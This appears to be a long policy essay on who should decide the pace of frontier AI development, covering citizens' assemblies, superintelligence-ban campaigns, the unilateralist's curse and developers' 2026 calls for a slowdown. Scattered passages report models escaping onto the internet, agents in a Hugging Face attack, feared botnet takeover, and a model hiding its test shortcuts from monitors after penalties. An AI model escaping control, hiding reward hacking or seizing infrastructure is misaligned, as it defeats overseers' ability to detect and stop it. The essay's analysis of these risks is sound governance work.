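Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave its residents a say in 1976, when Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for splicing genes from one species into another. The mayor feared a plague. The city set up a board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer, who heard evidence for months, according to Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026). They let the work go ahead under safeguards much like those scientists had recommended the year before. Not every resident had to agree, but people who would have lived near an accident took part in a decision that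 could have gone against the laboratory.

Refusing to develop advanced AI can also harm people. In November 2026 Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider, because AI-powered research might save his life. Since he has not consented to a delay and his neighbours have not consented to the risk, the consent argument gives all of them a claim to take part in a common decision, but it doesn't establish what that decision should be.

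### Pressure on governments

Even an executive who wanted to slow down would lose ground by doing it alone, and companies that slowed down together might break antitrust law. A government could impose the same limits on every company. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to back an international slowdown, according to *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang.

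Politicians have reasons to leave AI companies alone. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors, pledged at least $100 million for the 2026 midterms to elect a Congress that would override state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *'What Oligarchy Looks Like'* (2026). The fund and its affiliates spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and then ran for Congress, as a fellow candidate complains in The New Republic's *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*. Legislators who have seen this need a strong reason to regulate AI anyway, and the most obvious one is that it would win them votes.

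There is some evidence that public feeling can outweigh political spending on AI. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises The Intercept's analysis of spending records. The two largest networks of AI political funds put $50.7 million into the primaries, where they beat one of their chosen targets, and then largely stopped. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. According to The Intercept, they held back once they saw how voters felt about data centres and AI. In 2025, similar public feeling helped defeat a proposal in Congress, opposed by members of both parties, to override state AI laws.

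In both cases, though, opposition blocked something the industry wanted, and passing a new law is harder. In October 2026, Senator Mark Warner and two other Democrats introduced a bill on AI risk management and security, which PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) links to rising anxiety among voters. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a much more drastic bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Neither chamber has passed that bill, and Trump could veto it if both did.

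Public pressure can also fail to address alignment. Local communities voted on roughly 45 data centre measures in the midterms and passed about 33 restrictive ones, according to Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*. Voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strained infrastructure. The results give legislators good reason to regulate where companies build data centres, but little guidance on what AI models should be allowed to do.

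Some voters are worried about the models too. The candidate writing in The New Republic had planned to avoid AI for the first few months of the campaign, but people asked about it at every event in the first week. At a farmers market the following summer, a 73-year-old watermelon grower suggested that "rogue bots" might kill everyone. One candidate's memories are weak evidence about the country, but they suggest that concern about losing control has spread beyond people who work on AI.

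A law aimed directly at AI can also have unintended effects. The Sanders and Casar bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced development until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system whose training required at least 10²⁵ computing operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). But developers also use fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, to correct models that misbehave. Unless the final law made an exception for repairs, companies might have to leave known faults in place during the pause.

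A specialist could catch that problem while drafting the law, but specialists have been less successful at getting Congress to pass anything. The political argument is therefore strongest as a case for having voters pressure Congress and people who understand the systems write the details.

### Skills from outside the field

Some of the failures of 2026 had little to do with machine learning. In September, an OpenAI training run continued for hours after monitoring detected the model on the internet, partly because staff were unsure whether to stop it. A better training method would not have settled who had the authority to stop the run. People who run nuclear plants and airports have had to work out procedures for such decisions, and may know more about them than AI researchers do.

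Alignment is a small field compared with the industry it is supposed to make safe, and people in other fields already have much of the expertise it lacks. Competition lawyers could work out how rivals can cooperate on safety without breaking the law. Security engineers know how to contain hostile software, and social scientists study why organisations ignore warnings. People who study institutions could help design an inspection body that rival states would trust.

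Scott (2026), in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, calls for a response on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He also points to an open letter in which Yoshua Bengio asks workers at frontier companies to consider leaving. If they left, independent research might gain some capable people, but the companies could lose the employees who worry most about safety.

A larger group doesn't always do better work. The computer scientist Fred Brooks observed in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the newcomers need training and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. The number of possible pairs grows from 45 among ten people to 4,950 among a hundred. In alignment, it is also hard to tell good work from work that merely looks good, so a lot of new research could take up the time of the few people able to check it. This objection is much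 weaker for legal or organisational work, which doesn't need the same few reviewers.

A competition lawyer is also a professional, so this argument mostly supports including a wider range of experts rather than giving ordinary citizens a vote. The nearest thing to evidence that citizens can directly improve the work is a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, which trained a model on principles gathered from about 1,000 Americans. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the model's answers were less biased in some areas than those of Anthropic's standard model.

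*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits, before an emergency, within which officials may act quickly, and could later review whether they acted legitimately. Staff who knew these limits might hesitate less over whether to stop a run.

### Landemore and Tang's global assembly

Landemore and Tang describe a race among companies inside a larger race between the United States and China to have the strongest AI. American companies and officials justify the domestic race by saying that China will win if they slow down, so ending the international race would remove their best excuse. American voters, however, can put pressure on Washington but not on Beijing.

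They compare both races to a stag hunt, a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A party of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, and they go after hares only if they stop trusting the others to stay. Here the stag is a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the lead a company or country can gain by racing.

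A small model shows how much depends on trust. Two developers each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, they avoid catastrophe and get 4 points each. If both race, each gets 4 points unless there is a catastrophe. If only one races, it gets 6 points unless there is a catastrophe, and the other gets zero either way. A catastrophe leaves both with zero. The table gives a developer's average score for two levels of risk.

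| Developer's choice | Rival's choice | 50% risk of catastrophe from racing | 10% risk of catastrophe from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Slow down | 4 | 4 |
| Race | Slow down | 3 | 5.4 |
| Slow down | Race | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Race | 2 | 3.6 |

If the risk is 50%, the developer does best by copying its rival, as in a stag hunt. It should slow down if it is more than two-thirds sure that the rival will too. Being that sure is harder with more rivals. If there were five, each 90% likely to keep its word, the chance that all five would do so is only 59%.

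At a 10% risk, racing scores higher whatever the rival does, even though both would be better off slowing down together. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Proof that the rival had slowed down would not remove the incentive to race, because racing alone would then score 5.4 points, compared with 4 for slowing down too. With these scores, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the risk reaches one in three.

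Landemore and Tang say that neither race is a simple prisoner's dilemma, because a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone. That is true for leaders who think racing is very dangerous. Austin recounts that an official at the Federal Trade Commission told reporters America must win the race "absolutely", and that official may value the outcomes differently. Changing the official's mind would require better evidence of the danger or a penalty for racing.

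Landemore and Tang think that those who already want to slow down together need assurance, which they don't think requires a world government. Each side needs a way to verify what the others are doing and a witness that all of them believe. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do some of the checking. But the companies engage those evaluators and define the risk thresholds they use, so a rival company has little reason to rely on the evaluators' verdict, and a rival government has even less.

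Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Its members would be chosen by lot and have no AI company to protect. They couldn't inspect a model themselves, so they would depend on technical evaluators and would mainly make the findings more believable. The hardest question for the proposal is whether the Chinese and US governments would believe those findings. Both governments would first have to let the evaluators in, and a state that distrusts foreign evaluators may well distrust an assembly that listens to them.

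Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) made an earlier case for governing AI this way in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, though it would deal with climate change first.

In August 2026, a month before the essay with Tang, Landemore described how a worldwide process could work:

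1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from the technology and what it should never do. This could produce a draft set of principles within months.
2. People discuss the draft with each other online, helped by AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums. A final global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, then approves, changes or replaces the text.

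The result would have about as much force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but campaigners could cite it and governments might damage their reputations by ignoring it. Landemore also imagines that countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable chip supplies. She concedes that many countries that signed the Universal Declaration violate it daily.

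The first stage would put the companies' own models in charge of collecting and summarising public opinion about those companies, although the September essay calls for a witness independent of them. Landemore acknowledges the problem, citing an investigation by The Economist which found that AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries it compared them with. The later stages are meant to correct such distortions, but they would take years.

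AI companies have tried gathering public input on a smaller scale. OpenAI paid ten teams in 2023 to test ways of doing so, and Meta held online discussions among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about harassment in virtual reality. These experiments have given the public very little power. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which a small internal team wrote with advice from a handful of outside experts and from the model. No government or frontier developer appears to have agreed to follow the verdict of a global assembly.

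Not all scholars who favour democracy favour assemblies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers pay too much attention to randomly chosen groups and too little to the lasting publics that shape how people behave. An assembly meets for a limited time. If a company later ignored the assembly's verdict, a union or a political party would still be there to object, but the assembly might not.

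A standing council could avoid this. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 Americans, who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three model constitutions from a pool of candidates, and federal contracts would enforce their choices. This would give the council real power over companies that want government business, but only over the rules their models follow. The council could not stop a company from training a more dangerous model.

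### The Citizens' Track on AI

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to include community assemblies and global citizen deliberation in international AI governance. About 30 organisations support it, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and Global Citizens' Assembly. Its aim is for people to discuss AI where they live and for international negotiators to hear the results.

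It launched a white paper in July 2026, around the time of meetings in Geneva, and at the end of the month published recommendations for including citizens in the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. In September it was still holding workshops, online and in San Francisco and Washington, to design a toolkit for running the assemblies.

This would give the public a way to be heard, but no power to approve or block a model. The campaign has produced a network and a plan, but it has not yet visibly changed any government's or company's decisions. Its local approach could still help a later global assembly, which would need people in many countries who know how to run such meetings.

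### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*.

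Under these conditions, the ban would stay in place if either scientists thought superintelligence was unsafe or the public objected to lifting it. This answers the consent argument fairly directly, because the public could refuse even a risk that experts considered acceptable. But the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether there was enough agreement, or whose support would count, which matters because Americans might accept a risk that most of the world rejects.

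Scientific consensus may be the harder condition. In October 2026, around 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee the containment of dangerous models, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He argues that the recent incidents mostly reflect engineering failures and don't point to an existential risk. Researchers who disagree about failures they have already observed will probably find it even harder to agree on the safety of a system that nobody has built. Prince Harry, another signatory, wrote that "there is no second chance", which is why the scientists would have to agree beforehand.

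The statement's signatories, who rarely sign the same letter, included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder. Politicians have since taken up the idea. In February 2026 a member of Britain's House of Lords repeated both conditions and urged the UK to lead an international moratorium (Hunt, *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*). On 8 September Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the UK and make the government seek an international ban. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, the campaigner Miotti presents the statement as part of the momentum behind such laws.

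It is hard to tell how much of that momentum came from the statement. The bills in Britain and the United States followed a summer in which models escaped, which would have alarmed legislators anyway. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, Congress would have to pass another law to lift the ban, so a vote by elected politicians would replace both conditions. Unless it passes first, the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, which improves its chances of a hearing.

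### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The statement concerns one technology that does not yet exist. In March 2026 a coalition that the Future of Life Institute had helped to organise published a much broader set of demands, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Its 33 principles cover children, jobs and privacy as well as loss of control. The declaration repeats the call for a ban on superintelligence, with the same two conditions. It also says that powerful systems must have an off switch, and that highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control need a review before anyone develops them.

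The declaration also says that major changes to work, society and civic life would need "democratic support", which an order from a company or government could not replace. Overseers would need real authority to prohibit a system, and the declaration rules out industry self-regulation as a substitute. The planned Standards Authority would fail that test. However, the declaration does not say how the public would give or withhold its support, so a government could claim to have it based on an election, a referendum or a favourable poll.

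The coalition wrote the text at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (2026). Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the consumer group Public Citizen. These organisations represent millions of people and can keep up pressure for years, which an assembly chosen by lot cannot. But their leaders chose to take part, and people who welcome rapid AI development had no comparable role in the drafting. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reports that critics in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse the institute of alarmism that would slow innovation and help China.

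The Future of Life Institute launched an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states shortly before it published the declaration. The industry's political funds have raised far more, but some of the public pressure on politicians still comes from a campaign with its own donors and aims.

No legislature has adopted the declaration, and its clearest effect so far has been to give politicians a coalition to appear with. On 15 September the institute held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, whose scheduled speakers included Sanders, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, Bannon and the heads of two large labour organisations, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). It was a one-day event with invited speakers, not an assembly of members chosen by lot. Sanders and Casar used it to argue for a ban on superintelligence, and they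 introduced their bill the following week. In November campaigners were still collecting signatures through the *Pro Human Declaration* petition. They want a million names before they deliver it to policymakers and company executives.

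## What having only one try would imply about who should decide

Prince Harry wrote that "there is no second chance" in support of a ban that the public could refuse to lift. Nate Soares, writing about a catastrophe that would also be irreversible, argued that whoever could prevent it should act without waiting for everyone else to agree. The one-try premise is compatible with both conclusions because it makes a mistake more serious without showing who is most likely to make one.

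### What each side gains from the premise

Suppose one team's designs fail 5% of the time and another's 20%. If people survive the failures and each team gets three independent tries, the chance that all three fail is about 0.01% for the first team and 0.8% for the second, so either team will do. With only one try, choosing the weaker team adds 15 percentage points to the chance of disaster. The case for leaving alignment to professionals is therefore strongest when nobody can repair a failure, because all the skill has to be applied beforehand.

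Uninformed interference would also do more damage if there were only one try. After hearing that AI models take shortcuts, a legislature might reasonably order developers to penalise any model that wrote about cheating. Google did roughly that by accident, and its model took more shortcuts without mentioning them. If such a rule applied to an ordinary product, somebody would notice the problem and repeal it, but before a critical try, the monitors might lose their best warning and never find out why.

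The case for giving the public a say starts with why voters normally let officials make decisions that most people can't assess. They do so partly because they can remove those officials when things go wrong. An irreversible failure could take away that remedy, so the public would have to consent beforehand.

The demands for expertise and for public consent conflict less than they seem to. Taking a kidney from a living donor requires a better surgeon than stitching a cut does, and the hospital also questions the donor more carefully beforehand. The demands conflict when experts want to go ahead and the public refuses, or the other way round. If going ahead can't be undone, that favours refusing, since people can usually reconsider a refusal later. But either group may be the more cautious one. In 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for a slowdown that an elected president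 rejected.

If people can correct AI's failures, the case for leaving decisions to professionals and the case for requiring public approval both weaken. Airline passengers can't judge the design of a wing, but they can see how often planes crash, and regulators can change the rules after an accident. The public could similarly judge AI developers by their results. Professionals would have less reason to demand the final say, because people could notice a bad decision and reverse it. The public would have less need to approve every step in advance, because victims could sue and voters could replace the people responsible.

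There may be a period when AI failures are survivable, followed by one when they are not. People could judge weaker systems by results and require approval in advance for systems that might take control. But they may not recognise the first critical try when it comes, so somebody has to set up the approval process while failures still look survivable, even though it will seem least necessary then.

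### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen study the idea and decide that it would do more harm than good. The twentieth reaches a more optimistic estimate and goes ahead, and the temperature falls for everyone. The example illustrates how, when any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and that member has often made a mistake.

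Something similar happened in Australia in 1859. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two to hunt. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

In the mathematical version, N people each estimate the value of some act, and each estimate is the true value plus a random error. If the act is harmful and each person has a probability p of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that nobody makes the mistake is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one person acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

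Five developers of frontier models signed the White House accord, along with the chipmaker Nvidia. If each of the five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, and any of them can go ahead alone, the chance that at least one goes ahead with a dangerous system is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten developers, it would be 65%.

Everyone in this model wants what is best for all. Real developers also want revenue and don't want to lose to each other, which probably makes them more likely to judge an unsafe system safe.

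Bostrom and colleagues also worked out how well-meaning people should allow for the curse when they can't consult each other. In their example, a person who is the only one able to act should go ahead whenever they estimate that the benefit is above zero. If four people are able to act, each should wait until their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero, roughly the size of a typical error. A developer that thinks a system is safe when its four rivals don't should likewise suspect that it has missed something.

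Acting alone has sometimes turned out well. Most of the people with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably wouldn't have voted to leak them, but Daniel Ellsberg leaked them anyway, and the public learned how badly the Vietnam War was going. Bostrom and colleagues admit it isn't clear that more conformity would have improved history, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites that admission in arguing against them. The objection is weaker for AI, because the historical record contains only mistakes that humanity survived. A rule against releasing a dangerous system on one's own also needn't stop anyone from telling the public about it.

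### Majorities, vetoes and shared blind spots

If three of the five developers had to agree before any of them went ahead, at least three would have to make the same mistake. The chance of that is about 0.9%. If all five had to agree, the chance would be 0.001%.

Those figures depend on the developers making their mistakes independently, which they probably don't. Companies that use similar training methods and tests can miss the same fault. Suppose that half of each developer's 10% error comes from a blind spot that all five share. The table shows how often a dangerous system would go ahead with and without the blind spot. The last column shows how often a safe system would go ahead if each developer also had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous.

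| Who must agree | Dangerous system goes ahead, independent errors | Dangerous system goes ahead, shared blind spot | Safe system goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 28% | over 99.9% |
| At least three of five | 0.9% | 5.1% | 99% |
| All five | 0.001% | 5.0% | 59% |

The blind spot lowers the risk when anyone can go ahead, because the developers now tend to make mistakes about the same systems. But it makes the majority rule about six times as risky and unanimity about 5,000 times as risky. Adding more voters with the same blind spot would never bring the risk below 5%.

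Unanimity would also hold back 41% of safe systems, some of which might have produced medicines or better defences against hackers. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, since any member with a veto can block a good plan, as happens on the UN Security Council. If the developers were more nervous and each misjudged 30% of safe systems, unanimity would let through only 17% of them, compared with 84% under majority rule.

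If a failure could kill everyone and the errors were independent, it might be worth losing many useful systems to reduce the risk from 0.9% to 0.001%. With the shared blind spot, losing the same systems reduces the risk only from 5.1% to 5.0%, which is far too little to justify the loss.

Adding someone who makes different mistakes would help much more. An outside reviewer who caught 70% of the systems that all five developers had missed would cut the 5% to 1.5%. But outsiders need some judgement as well as independence. Vetoing systems by coin toss would halve the risk, but it would also block half of the safe systems.

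Letting only developers vote would also bias the decision toward building, because it would exclude people who never started a company to build superintelligence because they thought it too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem in general terms, and describe a case where two of the three people able to act favour acting, while nearly all of the millions affected oppose it. They leave open whether everyone affected should vote.

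### Stopping a system and designing one

It is much safer to give non-experts the power to stop an AI system than the power to design one. Designing a safe system means finding a training method that works among a great many that don't, while stopping one takes only a yes-or-no decision about that system. If they stop a system by mistake, it usually stays on a server, and somebody can reconsider the decision later.

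A non-expert body could reduce the risk even if it were a rather poor judge. Suppose that a dangerous system could go ahead only if both a developer and this body approved it, and that the body failed to recognise the danger 40% of the time, four times as often as any one developer. If its mistakes were independent of the developers' mistakes, the chance that the system went ahead would fall from 41% to about 16%.

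The body's mistakes won't be independent if it hears only what the companies want it to hear. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that evaluators working inside Anthropic would stay independent without government backing. Either the industry would pay them as well as its own engineers, or they would earn far less than the engineers beside them and eventually apply for engineering jobs themselves. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires them to.

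Stopping the wrong system does harm too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a programme that used it to secure important software. An order blocking all use of Mythos would have left the defenders to find these some other way. Rules with a narrow scope would limit such losses. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's June proposal covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

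A body that can stop an AI project can also use that power to control the system's design. Under a federal bill that two members of Congress drafted in June 2026, licensed auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate and say what it should do differently. An aide to one of the sponsors told Transformer that the final version would make companies do whatever the auditors thought necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. Auditors with enough technical staff might use this power well. But a citizens' body would be designing the system itself if it withheld approval until a company adopted the body's favourite training method.

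Anthropic writes that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A lay body could reasonably decide how much danger should trigger a pause and leave specialists to measure the danger. But a wrong decision to lift the pause could be final. The safest arrangement would require both technical reviewers and the public to agree before anyone lifted it, as the Statement on Superintelligence proposes, even if that delayed some safe systems.

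Legislators are mostly not AI experts themselves. Senator Chris Coons complained in September that some members of Congress weren't as current on AI as the country needed, according to The Business Times' *‘Whoever wins AI wins’*. Their lack of expertise would be a severe handicap in writing rules for training, but it matters less for deciding who may order a stop and how long it should last.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

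The developers themselves spent much of 2026 asking for a way to slow down. In June, Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Its main reason was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building AI. By May, Claude was writing over 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. The length of task that leading models could complete reliably was doubling about every four months, down from every seven months.

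Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thought compliance would be harder to check than in nuclear arms control, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. One company could easily pause alone, but that would mostly change which developer was in the lead.

In late July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that progress might soon require a slowdown, which no single company could risk starting. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) reported that by early September OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki thought no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped for voluntary slowdowns until the industry had shared safety standards.

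Amodei made the most detailed appeal on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The AI agents in the Hugging Face attack did little damage, but their behavior worried him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of more capable agents with similar aims could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed slowing development enough to align each model and let outsiders check it, without halting training.

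Amodei thinks slowing AI development would have made little sense in 2023, because looking for alignment risks in the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This depends on lessons from current models holding for far stronger systems, which Yudkowsky doubts.

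Altman replied within hours that he agreed. He said OpenAI had been discussing the matter for weeks and would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026). His reply did not commit OpenAI to any particular speed. In November Amodei called for legislation with speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development.

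Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks commercial ambition comes first, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and would benefit from all of the proposals. Even a sincere executive in that position shouldn't decide how slow AI development needs to be.

### Whether involving the public would cost time

Public deliberation takes months. If the length of tasks that AI models can do keeps doubling every four months, it would grow nearly fivefold during a nine-month process, and any safety rule that had to wait for the result would come late. Although the June draft bill would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, the policy writer Anton Leicht supported it, partly because waiting for a better bill would have taken more time. Congress still hasn't passed a law of this kind.

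However, delaying a safeguard is different from delaying a more powerful system. If development continues at full speed, each month of debate is another month without the safeguard. But if development slows, alignment researchers can use that month to work on the systems they already have, since most of them don't need to attend the debate.

In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop gene-splicing research until they had discussed its dangers. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on safety guidelines much like those the Cambridge residents later chose. The scientists had far less money at stake than AI companies do.

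Public involvement might also make a slowdown possible. Developers may need government permission to pause together because of antitrust law, and politicians are more likely to give it if voters want it. Landemore and Tang designed their global assembly partly to give rivals enough confidence in each other to slow down.

Amodei also thinks a slower pace would give society time to deliberate. But if slowing down has to wait for deliberation, and deliberation has to wait for a slower pace, neither will happen. Legislators could avoid this by creating now a temporary power to stop dangerous systems, and letting a slower public process decide whether to keep it.

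### The objection from rivals

One careful company can't do much by stopping alone. In the example with five developers, if one stops, the chance that another wrongly goes ahead with a dangerous system falls only from 41% to 34%. If four stop, it falls to 10%. The first to stop would probably be one of the more careful companies, so the real improvement might be smaller. Anthropic warned in June that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up.

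Trump applied the same reasoning to countries. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters the day after Amodei's essay appeared. He also argued that winning would help the United States deal with AI's risks, according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). David Sacks objected that companies frightened by their own unreleased models could slow down without anyone's permission. He suspected them of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors, as The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports. Sacks is right that one company can slow down by itself, but a joint slowdown with its competitors would reduce the risk much more, and the company may well need permission to agree to one.

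National laws don't solve the problem either. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if each country decides for itself, the one with the most favourable estimate of the project is the most likely to allow it.

Amodei wants democracies to stay as far ahead as possible so that they have room to slow down, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He also wants export controls and better protection against theft of companies' models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

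These measures could make an agreement with China harder to reach. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Still, the White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, argues that China is worried about existential risk too. According to Common Dreams, the statistician Will Fithian wants American companies to immediately stop training new frontier models while the government negotiates with China.

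The risk of slowing down depends on how close the rivals are. Suppose the leading developer has a 10% chance of losing control of its system if it hurries and a 5% chance if it slows down, while a careless rival would have a 20% chance. If only the first system mattered, and hurrying guaranteed that the leader would build it, slowing down would be safer as long as the rival had less than a one-in-three chance of overtaking. But the rival might build its own system soon after the leader does. Winning would then help only if the leader used its advantage to stop the rival or to protect people against the rival's system.

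Informed people disagree about how far China trails the West in AI. Alberto thinks China is so far behind that the West could slow down and keep its lead, whereas Kahn describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as almost equal to the best American models. The leading companies and the US government have much of the information needed to settle this, but both have reasons to make China look close.

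## Whether technical work can be separated from choices of value

How far China trails the United States in AI is a factual question that better information could settle, but information alone can't settle how much risk of catastrophe is worth taking to stay ahead. Many people hope to divide the work on AI this way, with experts solving the technical problems and society choosing the aims. Hassabis does so in his July essay, which leaves the testing of models to experts but not the choice of values. He also puts the technical work first, saying that the questions about values would remain "even if we solve these hard technical challenges".

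### The case for dividing the work

If making an AI system reliably pursue a given aim is a skill like bridge-building, people with very different politics can rely on the same alignment researchers. A town decides where to put a bridge and whether it should carry trains or only pedestrians. Engineers then work out how much steel it needs, without a public vote and without needing to care who will cross.

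*Alignment is not enough*, an essay about who should control AGI, calls alignment "value-free" when the AI does what its makers want and doesn't do things that almost nobody would want, such as gathering power so that its makers can't turn it off. Strong alignment would mean an AI that does what humanity collectively values, or would value if people were more enlightened. Unlike value-free alignment, it would probably require answers to hard problems in moral philosophy.

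Anthropic's 2023 experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project gives some support to separating technical work from choices of value. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes training one model on principles from the public and another on Anthropic's own, with everything else kept the same, including the random seeds. The public's model scored 72.3% on a test of general knowledge and the company's scored 72.4%. At least for a chatbot of that time, developers could replace one list of values with another without changing the training method or making the model less capable.

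### Two panels and a 2% risk

The bridge comparison leaves out the decision about how much risk of collapse to accept. Someone has to make that decision because no bridge is certain to stand, and engineers can't calculate the answer from the loads.

Suppose two panels receive the same report on a superintelligence and believe all of it. According to the report, launching now carries a 2% chance of killing everyone, and ten more years of safety work would reduce this to 1%. A successful launch would end death from disease, old age and accidents.

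The first panel wants as few as possible of the people now alive to die, so it votes to launch now. Launching now has an expected toll of 160 million, or 2% of eight billion. Waiting ten years would lower that toll to 80 million, but about 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), so some 620 million would die during the wait.

The second panel also counts the people who would never be born if humanity died out. If there would otherwise be 100 billion of them, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves another billion lives on average. That outweighs the harm of waiting, so this panel votes to wait. It would vote against waiting if there were fewer than about 54 billion future people, which is roughly four centuries of births at today's rate.

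A panel could ignore future generations and still vote to wait if it thought killing people was worse than failing to save them. With these numbers, it would have to count a death caused by the launch as about eight times as bad as a death from disease.

Better tests could change the 2% figure, which might lead any of these panels to change its vote. But no test of the AI can show how much a future person matters morally, or whether killing is worse than letting someone die.

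### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

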